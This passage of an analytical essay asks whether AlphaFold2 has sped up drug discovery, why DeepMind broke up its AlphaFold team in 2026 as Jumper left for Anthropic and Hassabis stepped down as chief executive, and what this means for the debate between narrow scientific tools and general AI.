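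Drugs normally take 10 to 15 years to develop, so a project that began with AlphaFold2's first public predictions in July 2021 would produce a medicine between 2031 and 2036. Hill and Stein describe a much faster case, the HIV drug saquinavir. Researchers published the structure of its target in 1989, and American regulators approved the drug in 1995, after the AIDS epidemic led them to speed up reviews. At that pace, a drug based on a 2021 prediction would arrive in mid-2027. The lack of an approved AlphaFold drug in 2026 is therefore roughly what we should expect, however useful AlphaFold2 proves to be.

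This is a good answer to people who call AlphaFold a medical failure. It doesn't excuse Isomorphic for missing a date that Hassabis chose himself, and it applies less well to binding tests, which come years before approval. Even for those tests, Hill and Stein had only three years of data after the release. By the same reasoning, it is too early to cite AlphaFold as proof that AI cures diseases.

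### Tools, laboratories and patients

Hill expects the effect on medicine to stay small for some time. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), he said that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not have "any meaningful impact" on its rate. That claim is stronger than anything in his paper, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes one year of work to find the protein's structure, five years of other research and six years of trials and approval. A perfect structure predictor would cut the total from 12 years to 11, making the process about 9% faster.

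AlphaFold2 is the best example for campaigners who say narrow tools are enough. It did its one job superbly but has so far had no measurable effect on the next stage of drug research, which is awkward for them. They can answer that people should build more tools, one for each bottleneck. But Hill and Stein describe a shortage of knowledge about what thousands of obscure proteins do. If better AI could supply that knowledge by reading everything relevant, forming hypotheses and choosing the experiments, it would look more like Amodei's virtual biologist than like AlphaFold2, and AlphaFold2's modest results would count against the claim that narrow tools are enough.

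The same arithmetic applies to general AI. In the example, a system that eliminated all six years of research would halve the total time, and greater intelligence wouldn't shorten it further unless the trials also became shorter. Some research time would remain anyway, because cells and animals take time to respond. If laboratories and trials are the main obstacle, as Javorsky argues they are for cancer, AlphaFold's record weakens the case that general AI would bring quick cures.

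Defenders of general AI would have a stronger argument if they claimed that it could reduce drug failures rather than speed up trials. Two-thirds of drugs fail in the second phase of trials, when companies begin to learn whether a drug works in patients. A system that chose targets well enough to double the success rate in that phase would double the number of drugs reaching the third, even if each trial took just as long. That would be a huge benefit, but AlphaFold2 provides little evidence about whether any AI could achieve it, because a protein's shape doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a sick person. A narrow system trained on genetic and medical records might also achieve it, if somebody collected the records.

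Hill and Stein's data can't yet show whether the shortage is of better tools or of laboratory work, but data from the next few years might. If biologists mainly needed time to study the proteins that AlphaFold2 brought to their attention, binding tests on those proteins should start to rise as the papers on disease accumulate, even without more capable AI.

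## What DeepMind and John Jumper did after the prize

While biologists were working through AlphaFold2's predictions, DeepMind was moving the people who had built the system to other projects. By August 2026, John Jumper had announced a move to a rival, and Demis Hassabis had stopped running the lab day to day. The reasons for these changes matter to both sides of the debate about general AI, because DeepMind knows better than anyone what it takes to build a system like AlphaFold and had to decide whether to build more.

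### The break-up of the team

Jumper announced on Friday 19 June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years, according to the Reuters story *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026). *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the day as Thursday and reports that both companies confirmed the move. In the same week, Noam Shazeer, who had jointly led the development of Gemini, said he was going to OpenAI.

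Google had moved Jumper away from protein science before he left for Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, joined "Code Strike", an internal team Google had formed to make its models better at writing software. The *Financial Times* reported this in July, and 94040's *Google*, an investor's blog, reproduces the passage. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, also described Jumper as a key member of Google's AI coding team. Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, are following him to Anthropic. Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, earlier in the year, so Jumper may well end up closer to biology there than he was in his last months at Google.

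The *Financial Times* reported on Wednesday 29 July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The newspaper drew on its own analysis of job moves and on people familiar with the matter. DeepMind confirmed that the reassigned researchers had gone to projects based on Gemini and to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had joined Isomorphic Labs, the drug company. Nearly a quarter of the authors who had worked full-time at DeepMind had left the company altogether.

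The loss of nearly a quarter of the main AlphaFold2 paper's authors may be ordinary turnover. Counted from the paper's publication in July 2021, it comes to 5% or 6% a year over five years, which is not much in an industry where companies constantly poach each other's staff. Who left matters more than how many. A DeepMind employee told the *Financial Times* that Jumper, Adler and Pritzel had been "instrumental, important, core members", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

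Accounts differ on when the reassignments happened. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of them took place more than a year earlier, which would put them before August 2025 (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*). The *Financial Times* put most of them within the past year. Both could be roughly right if the team broke up gradually, but the timing matters because Google's worries about coding became acute only in 2026.

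### Kohli's account of the new strategy

Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's science team, told the *Financial Times* that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind is now also building Gemini-based systems that assist scientists and should eventually automate parts of the scientific process.

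The Decoder goes further than Kohli did when it writes that DeepMind is abandoning its old approach. DeepMind is still working on enzyme design, fusion and genomics, which are specialised problems of the old type. In February 2026 Manyika and Hassabis were still presenting specialised systems as successes. One, which checks people with diabetes for a preventable cause of blindness, had done 600,000 screenings, and new partnerships in India and Thailand are due to add at least six million over the next decade.

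AlphaFold remains in use. Scientific American reports that the public database and the prediction server are still available. EMBL, which runs the database with DeepMind, has announced that the partnership will continue and has updated the predictions to match the latest protein sequences. However, DeepMind no longer has a team whose main job is to improve AlphaFold.

### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

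On 5 August, a week after the *Financial Times* report, Google announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of DeepMind. He became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and remains chief executive of Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the lab and now reports to Sundar Pichai. Google described the changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026).

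In their notes to staff, Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis described fairly distinct roles. Kavukcuoglu wrote that his main focus was "our ambitious Gemini roadmap", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis, who has always wanted to build AGI, wrote that it now felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) also quotes him as writing that "It's time for AI to prove its unequivocal value to the world", ideally by helping to cure diseases like cancer. This is surprising after his years of calling AlphaFold a proof point. He presumably meant value that nobody could dispute, and AlphaFold2's effect on medicine is still open to dispute.

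Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left on the same day to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is one of its founding investors, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

### Three explanations

People have offered three explanations for the end of the AlphaFold team: the task was largely complete, DeepMind had decided general systems were a better route to discovery, or competition over language models had pulled researchers away. The table compares how well each fits the main facts.

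| What happened | Task largely complete | General systems better for science | Competition over language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some authors went to Gemini projects | Explains why they were free, not where they went | Good fit if the projects are scientific | Good fit |
| Some went to enzymes, fusion and genomics | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Jumper and Adler went to a coding team | Explains why they were free, not where they went | Fits only if better coding leads to automated research | Good fit |
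| Many moves came before August 2025, by DeepMind's account | Good fit | Possible | Weaker fit, since the coding push came later |

Most of the scientists Scientific American interviewed thought the job was done. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, said DeepMind had picked protein structure because the company could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group developed some of the methods that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done the same.

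This explains why DeepMind could spare the team, but not why it broke the team up when it did. Moult had called the problem "largely solved" in 2020, yet DeepMind kept working on it and released AlphaFold3 in 2024. There was also plenty left to do. Moult mentions proteins that switch between several shapes as they work, and how molecules bind to them. Perhaps DeepMind had run out of work that suited it. Predictions for RNA and antibodies are poor largely because there is too little data to learn from, and a company that is good at designing networks can't do much about that without a lot of laboratory work. Moult and Marks are also outsiders, who can judge whether the decision was sensible without knowing why DeepMind made it.

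Kohli's explanation is that DeepMind now sees general systems as a good way to do science, and he is well placed to know because he is in charge. DeepMind gave a similar explanation in a statement reported by 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), which said the staff moves reflected its evolving scientific priorities. DeepMind also has direct experience with both kinds of system. If its scientists had found that Gemini-based assistants produced more discoveries per researcher than another AlphaFold would, we would expect moves like these. Other well-informed people and companies are making similar bets, including Dean with Discovery Loop and Anthropic with Claude Science.

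But Kohli was explaining a reorganisation to a newspaper that was about to report it, and companies generally prefer to present reorganisations as strategy. Google also has a commercial reason to use Gemini wherever it can, whether or not it is the best tool for biology. And if DeepMind had concluded that specialised systems were the slower route, it would be odd to assign some of its most experienced protein researchers to enzymes and fusion.

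The evidence for competition is the most detailed, though much of it comes from anonymous employees. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee. They said the company had spent 2025 defending its search business and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while its rivals got ahead in coding. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was meant to catch up, was due in June 2026 but was still unreleased in August. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Another said Google usually responds to poor results with "a huge reorg", moving people and computing power to fix the problem.

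The Decoder reported that some Google researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than their own, and that Kavukcuoglu and Google co-founder Sergey Brin had personally joined Google's coding effort. Brin told staff in a memo that they had to "urgently bridge the gap" to win what he called the final sprint. Jumper's transfer to that team therefore seems unlikely to have been a judgement about protein science.

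A defender of Google could answer that coding is the route to scientific discovery. Brin wanted the models to become the main developers of code, which would help AI improve faster, and better AI could then do more science. Hassabis might accept some version of this, since he always planned to solve intelligence first, but he doesn't seem to have been the one pushing for coding. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, wrote that Google needed to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about other research directions, such as models of how the world works. Shipper is an outside observer, and Google did not blame the delayed models for the change of leadership.

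According to Scientific American, Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. This suggests that the team had fewer defenders in the company than you would expect from its scientific record, though it doesn't show that anyone closed the team to save money.

None of this shows why Jumper went to Anthropic. The employees Nolan interviewed attributed the departures in general to aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind, and hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. Other DeepMind staff objected to Google's April deal with the Pentagon, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over it in June. Jumper could have had any of these reasons or none. It would be a mistake to treat his move as a Nobel laureate's judgement in favour of general AI, especially as Google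 already had him working on a general model.

The most plausible account combines all three explanations. AlphaFold's success at its original task freed a group of very good researchers, some of whom went on to similar problems elsewhere in science. Kohli's new strategy explains some of the moves to Gemini. Competition best explains why Jumper and Adler ended up working on code. Counting how many authors went to Gemini, and how many to enzymes, fusion and genomics, would be strong evidence of how much each explanation matters.

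### What follows for the two camps

If the task was largely complete, AlphaFold is a good example for campaigners who favour narrow tools. The project reached a definite goal, and its result stayed available after the staff moved on. DeepMind released AlphaFold3's inference code and let academics use its trained model, and independent groups have since built their own versions. Moult doubts that the team's break-up will seriously affect how useful the work is. Companies could not so easily stop work on a general agent that they had to keep supervising and updating. But the example is also awkward for campaigners, because DeepMind had the money and talent to repeat AlphaFold's success and did not find another problem of the same size and put the whole team on it. That fits Hassabis's remark that few problems resemble protein folding.

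Defenders of general-AI labs can cite a completed task as evidence that DeepMind manages research well. It is not evidence about AGI, because an institute with no interest in AGI could also finish a project and close it.

Kohli's explanation would help the labs' defenders most. It would be a real problem for the claim that narrow tools are enough, because the people with the best record of building narrow scientific tools would have looked at the alternatives and put much of their effort elsewhere. But the evidence would then be DeepMind's judgement in 2026 and any results behind it. The prize would become less useful to the defenders as a reason to trust the new strategy, because the committee honoured a product of the strategy that Kohli says has changed.

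Even then, campaigners who ask only for tool AI could reply that a Gemini-based assistant suggesting experiments for a scientist to approve could pass Aguirre's test if it had little autonomy. A system that automates research from beginning to end would be much harder to call tool AI, and Kohli expects to automate at least parts of the process.

Defenders of the labs say that the pursuit of AGI funds science like AlphaFold. But if competition to build general models instead moves scientists from such work to coding products, the prize is evidence of what DeepMind did under less commercial pressure, and a poor guide to what it will do now. The defenders could reply that the shift is temporary, and that the science will resume on a far larger scale once the models are good enough. They may be right, but this is a forecast, whereas AlphaFold was appealing as an example because it had already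 happened.

Campaigners who want society to build narrow tools instead of AGI could rightly say that competition is not evidence against those tools, since a company may drop a useful project for unrelated reasons. But somebody has to pay for the tools. If free scientific tools bring a company little revenue, the market will produce too few, even when the tools are excellent. Campaigners would then need large-scale public funding as well as limits on AGI. Such funding has a precedent, since public money paid for much of the Protein Data Bank, but it is a bigger request than asking companies to stop one kind of research and continue another.

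### Whether general models have overtaken the 2024 evidence

The clearest challenge to the 2024 evidence comes from mathematics. By July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Those problems were written for school students by people who already knew the answers. In the work Kohli described to Sequoia Capital, a large language model found new algorithms and proved results that people had studied for years. This is a more serious challenge because nobody had the answers in advance.

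In 2024 campaigners could say that the most impressive AI result in science had come from a narrow system. That argument no longer works for mathematics, where general models now do original research. Their proofs are strong evidence that general models can reason about hard problems, but they don't show that such models could get medicines to people much sooner, because a proposed drug, unlike a proof, has to be tested in cells, animals and patients.

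The closest results from experimental science are smaller. Omar Yaghi's group grew better crystals with ChatGPT's advice, and AI co-scientist suggested existing drugs for liver fibrosis that then did well in laboratory tests. In both cases the model supplied a list of suggestions, and researchers had to test them in the laboratory to learn which were good. AlphaFold2 is probably still the larger achievement in laboratory science, but anyone who cites it as a sign that general models can't do serious research is relying on evidence two years out of date.
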